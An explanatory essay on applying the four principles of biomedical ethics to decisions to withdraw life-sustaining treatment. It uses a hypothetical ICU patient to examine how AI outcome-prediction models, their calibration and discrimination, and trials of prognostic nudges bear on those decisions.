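# The Four Principles of Biomedical Ethics and the Use of AI in Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment

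## What are the four principles, and how are decisions to withdraw treatment made?

Life-sustaining treatment, such as mechanical ventilation or dialysis, is treatment without which the patient would probably die soon. Withdrawing it means stopping it after it has started, expecting that the patient will die. In Australia, most patients who die in an intensive care unit die after doctors have limited or stopped treatment (Ueno, Modra and Warrillow, *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care*, 2026). Doctors and ethicists often reason about these decisions using four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Hospitals and researchers are now developing AI tools that predict whether a patient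 will recover, or what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and doctors and families will have to decide how much weight to give these predictions.

Ueno and colleagues describe what they call a typical, though hypothetical, patient. Mr A is 70 and frail, with advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive lung disease. Pneumonia has put him into septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. After ten days of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and drugs to support his blood pressure, he is still getting worse. At best, he faces a long recovery and a move to a nursing home. His family remember him saying more than once that he did not want to go to one. His daughter, who joins the discussions from overseas, wants treatment to continue, including a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck). Several staff members are uneasy about continuing.

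Mr A's unit also uses an outcome prediction model, a statistical or AI model that estimates a patient's chance of death, survival or recovery. On day ten, the model estimates that he has a 10% chance of leaving hospital alive, and a doctor mentions the figure to the family.

The figure could be badly wrong. Even if it is right, the chance may be worth taking. It could also matter little, if Mr A would have refused the life he would have if he survived.

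### The four principles

Beauchamp and Childress wanted norms that people could share while disagreeing about moral theory. A Kantian and a consequentialist explain differently why harming a patient is wrong, but both think it is wrong. Trujillo's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* presents the four principles as a way around the stalemate between such theories.

*Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* briefly summarizes Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Respect for autonomy includes a negative obligation not to subject other people's autonomous actions to controlling constraints. It also includes a positive obligation for professionals to disclose information, check that the person understands it and is choosing freely, and help them decide. Beneficence is the obligation to prevent and remove harm, to do good, and to weigh an action's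 possible goods against its possible harms. Non-maleficence is the obligation not to inflict harm. Justice is a group of principles about distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. The one that almost every theory of justice accepts is that like cases should be treated alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes doing good (beneficence) from not doing harm (non-maleficence). Rules of non-maleficence prohibit causing harm, and we must follow them impartially. Rules of beneficence require us to help others, which is usually more demanding, but we need not always do so impartially. For example, a doctor may do more for her own patients than for strangers, but she may not harm the strangers.

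*Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients* (Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues, 2009) sets out how all four principles apply to a decision to stop treatment. To respect autonomy, doctors consider the patient's known wishes, which may favour continuing or stopping. Under non-maleficence, they have to ask whether treatment that is very unlikely to succeed is now harming the patient. Under beneficence, they weigh the treatment's benefits against its burdens. Justice becomes relevant when intensive care is scarce and another patient has a better prospect of recovery.

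For Mr A, respect for autonomy means giving weight to what he said about nursing homes. More weeks of tubes and sedation seem harmful if they will not help him recover, but a one-in-ten chance of more life is a benefit if he would value that life. If another patient needs his bed, that patient also has a claim to it.

A single fact can bear on several principles, sometimes in an unexpected direction. The 2009 paper concerns patients in a vegetative state, who appear awake but unaware. Some brain scans have suggested that a few of these patients are conscious. Such a scan may strengthen the case for letting the patient die, because a conscious patient can suffer, though most people take it as a reason to continue treatment. Mr A's estimated 10% chance of survival likewise matters to the weighing of benefit and harm, to any comparison with other patients, and to what he would have chosen at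 those odds.

Each principle is prima facie, meaning it binds unless a weightier obligation overrides it. The idea comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. According to the University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics*, a person can determine their actual duty only by weighing the competing prima facie duties against the facts of the particular case. Trujillo quotes Beauchamp and Childress's view that it is a mistake to give any of the principles priority in advance. Principlism, as ethicists call this approach, therefore does not rank the principles. *Medical ethics*, an article in the British medical journal *BMJ*, recommends the approach to doctors but includes the caveat that the four principles "do not provide ordered rules". Anyone who uses them needs another method for settling conflicts between them.

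### Who decides, and by what standard

The simplest case is a patient who can make their own decisions. Mueller (2022) summarises the American law on such cases in *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*. A patient may refuse any treatment, or ask doctors to stop one already begun, even if they are not terminally ill. Treating someone against their will is battery, whatever the doctor's intentions. When a patient dies after an informed refusal, the courts regard the underlying disease as the cause of death and do not class the doctor's act as euthanasia or assisted suicide.

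The refusal must be informed and voluntary, and the patient must have decisional capacity, which is the ability to take in the relevant information, understand the situation, reason about it, reach a decision that fits their own values, and communicate it. Doctors should presume that patients have capacity, and rejecting medical advice does not by itself show that a patient lacks it.

Patients have a right to refuse treatment, but Ueno and colleagues write that in Australia neither patients nor their families can insist on treatment that the senior specialists agree is non-beneficial or harmful.

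Intensive care patients, however, often cannot make decisions because of sedation, coma or delirium (Rußwurm, 2025, *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*). Some have prepared an advance directive, a legal document that takes effect when they lose capacity. It may be a living will, which gives instructions about treatment, a health care power of attorney, which names someone to decide for the patient, or a combination of the two. All 50 American states treat a directive as an extension of the patient's autonomy, but only about a quarter of American adults have one, according to Mueller. Most critically ill patients in Australian hospitals do not have one either. The vignette mentions no directive for Mr A, only remarks he made, which are evidence of his wishes but not instructions.

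When a patient cannot decide, the decision usually involves a surrogate, often a relative, who decides or speaks for them. If the patient has not named one, most American states have a ranked list that typically puts a spouse, child or other close relative at the top. The ranking matters because two relatives may want opposite things. *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (Marshall and Korzick, 2025) summarises the Society of Critical Care Medicine's guideline, which calls for units to have a standard process for identifying and recording the legal surrogate.

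A surrogate's job is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if able to. Mueller recommends asking what the patient would tell us to do if they could wake for fifteen minutes, understand everything about their situation, and then had to go back into it. Mr A's daughter may have confused her own dread of giving up with her father's view of nursing homes, and this question separates the two.

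Asking what the patient would have wanted does not always produce an answer. *Between doing everything or letting go* (Ten and Tsai, 2026) presents a composite case of a young man whose heart stopped after sudden inflammation of the heart muscle, and who never regained meaningful neurological function. As his parents came to accept stopping treatment, his wife objected, "He always talked about our future." This was good evidence of his values, but not of what he would have wanted with a severe brain injury, which he had perhaps never thought about.

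If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the best-interests standard applies, which means choosing what is best for the patient overall, including the quality of the life that treatment could preserve. Australian laws once required surrogates to combine medical advice with the patient's best interests. Ueno and colleagues report that most now require surrogates to make the decision they honestly believe the patient would make, even if it might fail a best-interests test.

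In a best-interests decision, the surrogate and clinicians weigh the predicted chance of recovery directly against the burdens of treatment, because a burden worth bearing for a 60% chance of going home may not be worth bearing for a 10% chance. In substituted judgment, the surrogate needs the prediction to know what the patient would be choosing between, but it doesn't show how this patient felt about long odds.

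Some clinicians doubt that a predicted risk of death has much effect on these decisions. In *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy*, a clinician named Hua describes two routes to withdrawal. Sometimes the surrogate knows that the patient would not want prolonged treatment. More commonly, it gradually becomes clear that there is little hope of survival. Hua says that existing scores routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% to 90%, and that this does little to change whether the family wants to stop. This is one person's experience and weak evidence about families in general, but if Hua is right, a figure like Mr A's may influence his doctors more than it influences his daughter.

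### Time-limited trials

When the outlook is uncertain, a time-limited trial lets the team continue treatment for an agreed period and then decide again based on agreed signs, rather than choose immediately between stopping and continuing indefinitely. An American Thoracic Society committee defined the trial after surveying 100 clinicians, researchers, relatives of patients and others. *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness* (Kruser, Ashana and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a plan that clinicians make with the patient or surrogate. At the end of the trial, they may continue towards recovery, move to care focused on comfort, or extend the trial. The paper divides the process into four phases: consider, plan, support and reassess.

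Mr A's team might offer his daughter the option of keeping him on the ventilator for another week. They would agree with her beforehand on what would count as improvement, such as no longer needing drugs to maintain his blood pressure and waking properly when the sedation stops.

Rußwurm reviews several studies in which prognosis became more certain over the first days in intensive care. In one study, the best length for a trial of intensive care was four days for patients with advanced solid tumours. In patients over 80, certainty rose until day seven and then levelled off, with around 30% of the uncertainty remaining. No strong evidence establishes how long a trial should generally last.

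Evidence that the trials improve care is limited. Rußwurm found one prospective study, in which researchers trained staff at three public hospitals in California and compared 113 patients treated before the training with 96 treated after it. After the training, staff discussed patients' values and preferences in 98% of cases, up from 46%, and the average stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days. Mortality was almost unchanged, at 58.4% before and 58.3% after. With about a hundred patients in each group, a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed, so the researchers went too far in concluding that the trials had picked out precisely those patients who would not benefit from further treatment.

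It is also unclear how often doctors hold time-limited trials. Surveys that Rußwurm cites suggest that 8% to 25% of intensive care patients have one, while *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* reports that only 69 of 5,475 notes about seriously ill patients at 21 American hospitals mention one. Some of the gap arises because the populations differ, but some of what doctors call a trial may also lack the explicit agreement that Kruser and colleagues think distinguishes a trial from ordinary intensive care. They warn that a badly run trial can contribute to conflict with families and worsen existing inequities.

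A well-run trial may still end without agreement. In Ten and Tsai's case, the father wanted treatment for as long as possible, the mother feared more suffering, and the wife could not decide. The team set a trial, and after a week there was no meaningful neurological recovery. The parents gradually accepted comfort care, but the wife still struggled with it. Ten and Tsai think the purpose of a trial is to give people a setting in which to examine their disagreement, so they do not count this outcome as a failure.

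### Is stopping treatment worse than not starting it?

A time-limited trial makes sense only if doctors may stop a treatment they have started. Many ethicists and legal systems hold that they may, for the same reasons that would have justified not starting it. Mueller reports that American courts have repeatedly taken this view. The law in most Australian jurisdictions takes it too. *Burying our mistakes* cites professional guidance to the same effect from the American Medical Association and Britain's General Medical Council.

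Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019), in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, argue for the position with the case of Paula, born at 23 weeks. Her doctors put her chance of survival at 40% and would have withheld resuscitation if her parents had asked. The labour was too quick for that conversation, so they resuscitated her. A week later, after thinking it over, her parents asked the doctors to stop treatment. Her chance of survival was still 40%, but the doctors refused.

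It is hard to say what has changed, since the outcome of non-treatment, the cause of death, the doctors' intention and their responsibility for deciding well would all be the same as before. If intensive care was not clearly in Paula's interests at birth, having a breathing tube in place does not make it so. Wilkinson and colleagues add that reluctance to stop treatment harms both patients who endure treatment that should have ended and patients who never get a treatment that might have helped, because their doctors fear being unable to stop it.

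The ethicist Lars Ursin objects that actively causing something is morally different from letting it happen, and that switching off a ventilator counts as actively causing death. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that many ethicists and most legal systems class both withholding and withdrawing treatment as omissions, which explains how a country can permit withdrawal while forbidding lethal injections. But the law could have its categories wrong. Their better reply is that even if withdrawing treatment causes death more directly than withholding it, someone still has to explain why directness matters when nothing else differs. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* gives another reason to doubt the distinction. Life-sustaining treatment continues only because someone keeps prescribing it, so a doctor who continues it is also acting.

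Withdrawing treatment is ethically equivalent to withholding it only when other things are equal, and often they are not. The most important difference here is in how certain the prognosis is. After ten days on a ventilator, a patient's response to it usually makes the outcome less uncertain than it was on admission. When it does, this favours trying treatment and then stopping over never trying it.

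Clinicians' opinions are less settled than the guidelines on whether withdrawing treatment is ethically different from withholding it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite surveys in which health professionals felt strongly that withdrawing is more serious. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, a survey about critically ill children, 89% of respondents saw no ethical difference between the two.

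### Two meanings of futility

Doctors sometimes justify withdrawing treatment by calling it futile, a disputed judgment that can mean two things. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes quantitative futility, when the chance of a net benefit is too low, from qualitative futility, when the patient would survive with a very low quality of life.

A prediction model seems well suited to judging quantitative futility because it estimates the likelihood of death, but someone still has to choose the cut-off at which treatment counts as futile. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* mentions thresholds such as a 90% or 95% likelihood of death. Mr A's treatment is futile under the 90% threshold but not the 95% one, even though his condition is the same. A patient whose only alternative is death may reasonably want a treatment with far worse odds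 than Mr A's.

The problem remains even when doctors have a lot of experience with a treatment. If they call a treatment futile after it has failed in 100 patients in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

Qualitative futility depends on what counts as an acceptable life, which a survival estimate does not measure. In the original vignette, Mr A's doctors agreed that ventilation was non-beneficial because it no longer fitted his values. They relied on what he had said about nursing homes. Had he said the opposite, they could have reached a different conclusion even with the same lung condition and the same odds of survival. Disputes arise when a family rejects such a judgment by doctors.

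### Reading a prediction

Three measures help in judging a figure like Mr A's 10%. In the table's invented example, a model sorts 100 ventilated patients into three groups by their estimated chance of survival. Doctors then continue treatment for all of them, so it is possible to see who survives.

| Estimated chance of survival | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
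| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 58 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. This model is perfectly calibrated because exactly 10% of the patients with an estimate of 10% survived, and the survival rates in the other two groups also match their estimates.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC in the table is about 0.83.

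A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every estimate in the table, to 5%, 25% and 45%, does not change the ranking, so the AUC is still 0.83. But half of the patients given a 25% chance of survival would actually survive, so that figure would mislead their families.

Here, a false positive is a patient predicted to do badly who would recover if treatment continued. If doctors predict that the 10% group will do badly, and survival stands in for recovery, the table contains two false positives. Perfect calibration guarantees them, because a true 10% chance means that one patient in ten lives. Those two are 10% of the low group but only about 3% of all survivors, and a published "false positive rate" usually refers to the share of survivors. If doctors also predicted that the 50% group would do badly, there would be 22 false positives. If they then withdrew treatment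 from everyone in both groups, all 22 would die, and nobody could identify them afterwards.

Real models have similar AUCs. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Lung Immune Responses to Viral Infections* describes a model that researchers developed with data from more than 25,000 ventilated patients. It reached an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.821 for earlier benchmarks. Rußwurm considers a model with an AUC of 0.85 good at predicting mortality but not good enough to decide whether to end one person's treatment. The table suggests why. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients across a whole group, not whether a particular patient in the 10% group is one of the two who survived or one of the eighteen who died.

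Errors of calibration can be large too. Rußwurm cites a British study of intensive care patients with obstructive lung disease, the condition Mr A has. Clinicians put the chance of survival at 10% for the fifth of patients they thought least likely to live, but 40% of them survived. The gap was smaller across all the patients, and the estimates came from doctors, not a model. But if the figure Mr A's daughter heard were wrong by as much, the treatment she is asking for would have a two-in-five chance of saving his life.

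## What can AI tools predict, and does the prediction benefit the patient?

Mr A's 10% is his estimated chance of leaving hospital alive. Other tools that might inform a decision to withdraw treatment predict different things.

| What the tool predicts | Example |
|---|---|
| Death or survival | Mr A has a 10% chance of leaving hospital alive |
| Neurological recovery | If Mr A's heart had stopped, the chance that he would regain consciousness and independence |
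| The patient's preference | The chance that Mr A would agree to a tracheostomy |
| Other doctors' decision | The share of experienced specialists who would stop Mr A's treatment |

A preference predictor estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen, while a model of doctors' decisions estimates what other clinicians would do. Knowing that most specialists would withdraw ventilation does not establish that continuing it cannot benefit a particular patient. Outcome prediction models bear most directly on beneficence because they estimate the patient's chances of survival or recovery.

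*Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers in the field predict death and survival more than anything else. But many people over 80 value their abilities and quality of life after discharge more than survival, according to *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients* (Beil, Moreno and colleagues, 2024). Few researchers have tried to predict these outcomes, because measuring them usually takes a full assessment by a geriatric team. One model used age, frailty, earlier disabilities and similar facts to predict lasting loss of function in the year after intensive care, and its AUC was only 0.71. Beil and colleagues conclude that such predictions are not robust enough to determine major decisions about life-sustaining treatment. This limitation matters for Mr A because his remarks were about nursing homes, not dying.

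Predictions of neurological recovery matter most after a cardiac arrest or a head injury. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cerebral Performance Category scale, which doctors often use to grade recovery from 1 (a normal life with at most minor deficits) to 5 (death). A patient in category 3 is conscious but depends on others for daily support. Developers of a model that predicts "poor outcomes" have to decide whether to include category 3, and that decision is partly a judgment about what sort of life is worth having.

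The evidence for these tools is thin in places. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a 2026 review of AI models that use brain scans taken after head injury, reports AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.86 for predicting death within six months, again not recovery. Liberski and colleagues mention a study of 22 patients in which a blood protein, neurofilament light, predicted poor recovery after cardiac arrest with 100% specificity, meaning that no patient who recovered well had a level above the cut-off. Even if all 22 had recovered well, the true share of recovering patients with a misleading result could be as high as about 13%. Fewer than 22 did, so the upper limit is higher.

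### From hospital records to one patient's score

*Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* (Piasecki, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for patients who, like Mr A, need both a ventilator and drugs to support their blood pressure. The model uses data from the first 24 hours to estimate the chance of dying in intensive care.

They searched a database of admissions to a university hospital in Amsterdam between 2003 and 2016 and found 12,539 stays in which an adult received both treatments within the first day. They excluded 6,702 stays in which the patient left intensive care alive within 48 hours, mostly after routine surgery, and about a thousand others. That left 4,816 patients, of whom 1,235 (26%) died in intensive care.

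The researchers excluded patients who were well enough to leave by the next day, but at 24 hours a doctor can't know for certain who those patients will be. Unless she can recognise them in some other way, she will be using the model on a healthier group than the one it was trained on, and it will probably overestimate their risk.

The researchers then turned each patient's first day into a single row of numbers. A monitor records blood pressure repeatedly, but the model takes one value, so they averaged how far the pressure fell below a limit over the whole day. For mean arterial pressure, the limit was 65 mmHg. A patient who spent two hours at 55 mmHg and the rest of the day above 65 would get a value of 10 × 2 ÷ 24, or about 0.8. For most other measurements, such as blood tests, they kept the day's lowest, highest or average value. They dropped ten measurements that were missing for more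 than 70% of patients, which left 66 predictors.

The researchers trained the model on 2,889 patients, tuned its settings on another 963 and tested it on a separate 964. The algorithm, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the platelet count is below a certain level, and moves the estimated risk up or down. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The final version had 213 trees. To score a new patient, a computer runs the patient's 66 values through every tree, adds up the adjustments and converts the total into a probability of death.

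The model's AUC was 0.831 on the 964 test patients. Piasecki and colleagues also counted every estimated risk above 50% as a prediction of death. This rule identified 49% of the patients who died, but 28% of the patients predicted to die left intensive care alive. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from everyone above the cut-off, they would have let these survivors die. Nobody proposes doing this, and Piasecki and colleagues say that the model is not for clinical use.

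The calibration was decent, with a slope of 0.83, where 1 is ideal and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. At that slope, patients given a 90% risk of death have a risk of about 86%, so a family told that the chance of survival was 10% should have been told about 14%.

The patient's lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, influenced the model's estimates most, followed by age and the lowest platelet count. Liberski and colleagues warn that sedatives can mask a patient's neurological state, and ventilated patients are often sedated. The Amsterdam database had no information on chronic illness, so Mr A's lung disease would affect his estimate only as far as it showed up in his oxygen levels and ventilator settings. The model uses data only from the first 24 hours, so its estimate would not reflect the nine days of response to treatment that his doctors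 have watched.

Some of the deaths in the records used to train AI models followed decisions to stop treatment, so a model's predictions can reflect doctors' past pessimism as well as the course of the disease.

### How accurate are the models, and how accurate are doctors?

AUCs around 0.8 are common, but they are hard to compare. Piasecki and colleagues cite a model with an AUC of 0.945, far above their own. That model covered all intensive care patients, including many who were much less ill. Telling a dying patient from one who is recovering uneventfully is easier than ranking patients by risk when all of them are on ventilators and blood pressure drugs. They also cite a model for severe lung injury that reached 0.87 where it was developed and 0.91 on patients from elsewhere. Their own model has not been tested on patients from elsewhere.

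More data does not guarantee much better predictions. Liberski and colleagues describe a recent revision of SOFA, a score doctors use to track organ failure. Its developers used records of more than three million patients, but the AUC for death in intensive care rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. They were mainly trying to describe organ failure better, which partly explains the small gain. How far ahead a score predicts matters more. In a group of Polish patients, older scores had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for death in intensive care but only 0.66 to 0.71 for death after discharge.

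Accuracy also varies with age. When Beil and colleagues fitted simple models to younger patients and applied them to people of 80 and over, the models underestimated deaths across much of the range. But some very old patients do well. In another study they describe, researchers grouped patients of 80 and over by frailty and organ failure. In one group, mostly people in their nineties with very mild frailty, only 7% died within 30 days.

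Few of these tools have been tested in trials at the bedside. Liberski and colleagues say that most AI models for intensive care are based on past records, and that developers rarely report calibration or whether the model is useful to doctors. They found little evidence of routine, regulated use. Older risk scores have existed for about fifty years, yet no current intensive care guideline bases specific actions on them. In palliative care, developers also often report good AUCs but seldom connect them to any change in care, according to *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review.

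An imperfect model can still be useful if it improves on what doctors would do without it, and their record is mixed.

In *ICU physicians’ and internists’ survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, a study of 201 patients, doctors estimated the chance of survival with intensive care. The AUC was 0.63 for the intensive care physicians and 0.76 for the internists. *Physicians’ ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients* (Ramos, Dias and Forte, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.61 for predictions on 2,374 referrals to intensive care in Brazil. More experienced doctors did no better. The doctors could choose only among survival without disability, survival with severe disability and death, and such coarse answers lower the AUC. The most confident predictions are more relevant to withdrawal. Doctors expected 54 patients to die, and three of them lived.

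*Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result from Shanghai, where physicians correctly predicted whether a patient would be alive on day 28 in 90.1% of cases and nurses in 64.4%. But this percentage depends heavily on how many patients survive. In a unit where 90% live, someone who always predicts survival is right 90% of the time without being able to tell which patients will die.

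Doctors also seem to err in different directions in different settings. Oncologists tend to be too optimistic. Research cited in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) found that they correctly identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to twelve months. There is some evidence that intensive care staff are too pessimistic. *PREMIUMS* (Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues, 2022) asked doctors and nurses at a Belgian hospital to estimate the risk of death for patients admitted over twelve weeks. On average they predicted that 15.1% would die in intensive care, but 8.5% did. The British doctors who gave patients a 10% chance of survival were also too pessimistic, since 40% of those patients survived.

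The benefit of a good prediction may therefore depend on where the patient is being treated. In a cancer clinic it would mostly correct too much hope, while in intensive care it might more often correct too little, and the patient would benefit from continued treatment.

### Do predictions improve care?

The argument from beneficence is that these tools can help doctors recognise sooner that treatment will fail. The patient then spends less time with tubes, needles and sedation, and the family doesn't spend weeks hoping for a recovery that was never likely. The patient may also get to discuss this while still able to talk, though mainly before intensive care, because many patients there cannot take part in decisions.

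In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, researchers interviewed 19 clinicians who care for patients with advanced cancer about a model that predicts death within six months. The clinicians thought the model could limit aggressive procedures and give patients time to put their affairs in order and plan end-of-life rituals. They also worried that patients would suffer if someone communicated the prediction badly.

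In 2019, Manz and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether predictions prompt earlier conversations, at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. They wanted oncologists to hold more "serious illness conversations", which are structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what matters to them. All eight groups of clinics began with usual care. Every four weeks, the researchers introduced the intervention in two more groups, in random order, until all eight had it.

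Each week a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for every patient with an appointment. Clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, limited to those whose risk was at least 10%. They got a text message on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out. They also got a weekly email showing how many conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues.

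The trial covered 14,607 patients. Among high-risk patients, clinicians held a conversation at 3.6% of appointments before the change and 15.2% after it. Conversations with other patients increased too. The trial could not show how much of the increase was due to the prediction, because the lists, text messages and new emails began at the same time. Manz and colleagues think the opt-out reminder may have mattered most.

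*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by the end of which the trial included 20,506 patients. The increase in conversations lasted, with conversations at 13.5% of high-risk appointments compared with 3.4% before. Among patients who died, the share who had received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. After adjustment for clinic and period, the odds of such late treatment were 75% lower, a much larger drop than in the raw figures. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had received it, so I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

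ICU admissions in the last month of life, hospital deaths and hospice enrolment showed no clear change. Nobody measured whether patients felt better or received the care they wanted.

Of the 2,261 patients whom the model classed as high-risk, 35% had died by the end of the follow-up. Because most were still alive, the list would be a very poor guide to withdrawing treatment. This matters little when the list is used to prompt conversations about patients' priorities, since a patient who has that conversation and then lives another five years has lost very little.

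Later trials have had weaker results. In 2024, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* described a trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, in which prompting both clinicians and patients produced only marginally more conversations than in an active comparison group. *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) described a trial on hospital wards, which randomised 70 doctors caring for 314 patients whom a model classed as at high risk of death. Half the doctors received an email and a page when the model classed one of their patients this way. They recorded a conversation about future care with 34.7% of these patients, compared with 19.6% in the other group. But patients often have this conversation with somebody else, so some of the alerts may have changed only who wrote the note. When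 notes by any clinician were counted, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

An accurate prediction can also leave a doctor's plans unchanged. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 oncologists three invented cases of advanced lung cancer. The oncologists' unaided estimates of life expectancy were within a third of a reference figure 54.9% of the time. After they saw an estimate from a hypothetical algorithm, that share rose by about 21 percentage points. The increase was almost inevitable, because the researchers had built the algorithm's estimates around the reference figure. However, the oncologists were hardly any more likely to recommend palliative care or a conversation about future care. There may have been little room for change, since good evidence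 supports offering both to such patients early.

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues looked back at alerts that hospital doctors could accept or reject. The doctors' judgment did not meaningfully improve the prediction of who would die, but when they agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to document a conversation, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation order. An alert that a doctor rejects may therefore do nothing for the patient, even when it is right.

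The trial closest to Mr A's situation did not use AI. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,500 hospital stays by adults with chronic serious illness who had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. Some clinicians received a prompt in the electronic record to write down how they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. Others received a prompt to record whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why not. A third group received both prompts, and a fourth received neither.

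Neither prompt changed the length of stay or the number of deaths. Clinicians who had to answer the question about comfort care ordered it sooner, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5, and more of their patients went to a hospice. Writing down a prognosis alone had no detectable effect. The researchers examined 22 secondary outcomes, so one or two positive results might be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because a doctor can write that a patient will probably do badly without changing the treatment, while offering an alternative gives the family a decision to make.

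The pooled trial results do not show whether patients benefit. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of seven randomised trials with 125,666 patients, in which software searched electronic records for people who might need palliative care. Some of the systems used simple rules based on criteria such as age and diagnosis, not AI. Consultations were 2.67 times as frequent as under usual care, and do-not-resuscitate orders were 1.22 times as frequent. Deaths in hospital were 1.13 times as frequent, a borderline result from two trials. Families' reports of distress and of whether care matched the patient's goals did not differ significantly, but that comparison included only 262 people.

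The summary attributes the extra deaths to earlier recognition of dying and more comfort care, rather than to harm. That may be right, but a count of deaths cannot establish it, because some of those patients might have recovered with more treatment, and some who would have recovered might still have refused that treatment.

None of these trials tested whether doctors who see a prediction make better decisions about withdrawal. Most measured conversations, and even a trial that measured deaths could not identify the patients who died after withdrawal but would otherwise have lived. Larger studies may not answer the question either. Syfrah, a website that carries copies of trial registrations, lists one planned for 48 American hospitals and more than 78,000 patients with at least a 70% predicted risk of dying within a year. That trial uses the prediction only to select patients, and compares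 ways of providing palliative care. Syfrah also lists a completed trial of alerts triggered by a patient's prognosis, whose main outcome is the number of days patients spend alive and out of hospital. This outcome is closer to what patients care about, but it counts all those days as equally good.

### When is a small chance worth taking?

Suppose that Mr A's 10% is exactly right. It still does not follow that his doctors should stop, or that they should continue.

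Let p be the chance that he recovers if treatment continues. Let B be the value of recovery to him, and H the burden of going through treatment in vain. Count stopping now as zero. Continuing then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected burden of (1 − p)H, and it is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)H.

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, so continuing is worthwhile when

p > H / (B + H).

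The right-hand side is the threshold. If the value of recovery is twenty times the burden, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is four times the burden, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The table applies this to Mr A, first with his estimated chance of 10% and then with the 40% from the British study.

| B divided by H | Threshold | If his chance is 10% | If his chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
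| 20 | 4.8% | Continue | Continue |
| 9 | 10% | Evenly balanced | Continue |
| 4 | 20% | Stop | Continue |
| 1 | 50% | Stop | Stop |

A more accurate prediction helps only if it moves the estimated chance of recovery across the patient's threshold for continuing treatment. Correcting the estimate from 10% to 40% would change the decision from withdrawing to continuing for a patient who values recovery at four times the burden, and could save his life. It would make no difference for a patient who values recovery at twenty times the burden, because he should continue at either estimate.

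B and H have to be the patient's because they depend on what he cares about. One person would accept two months on a ventilator for a small chance of seeing a grandchild born, while another with the same lungs and the same odds would find those months unbearable and the life afterwards not much better. Doctors know more about what a tracheostomy involves and what survivors can usually do, and they should explain it, but they can't know from their training how much these things matter to Mr A. His daughter has to estimate his B and H, not her own.

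Fixed definitions of futility take this choice away from the patient. If doctors call treatment futile once the chance of death reaches 90%, they set the threshold at a 10% chance of recovery. In effect, they assume that every patient gives recovery nine times as much weight as the burden of treatment, or nineteen times as much if the cutoff is 95%.

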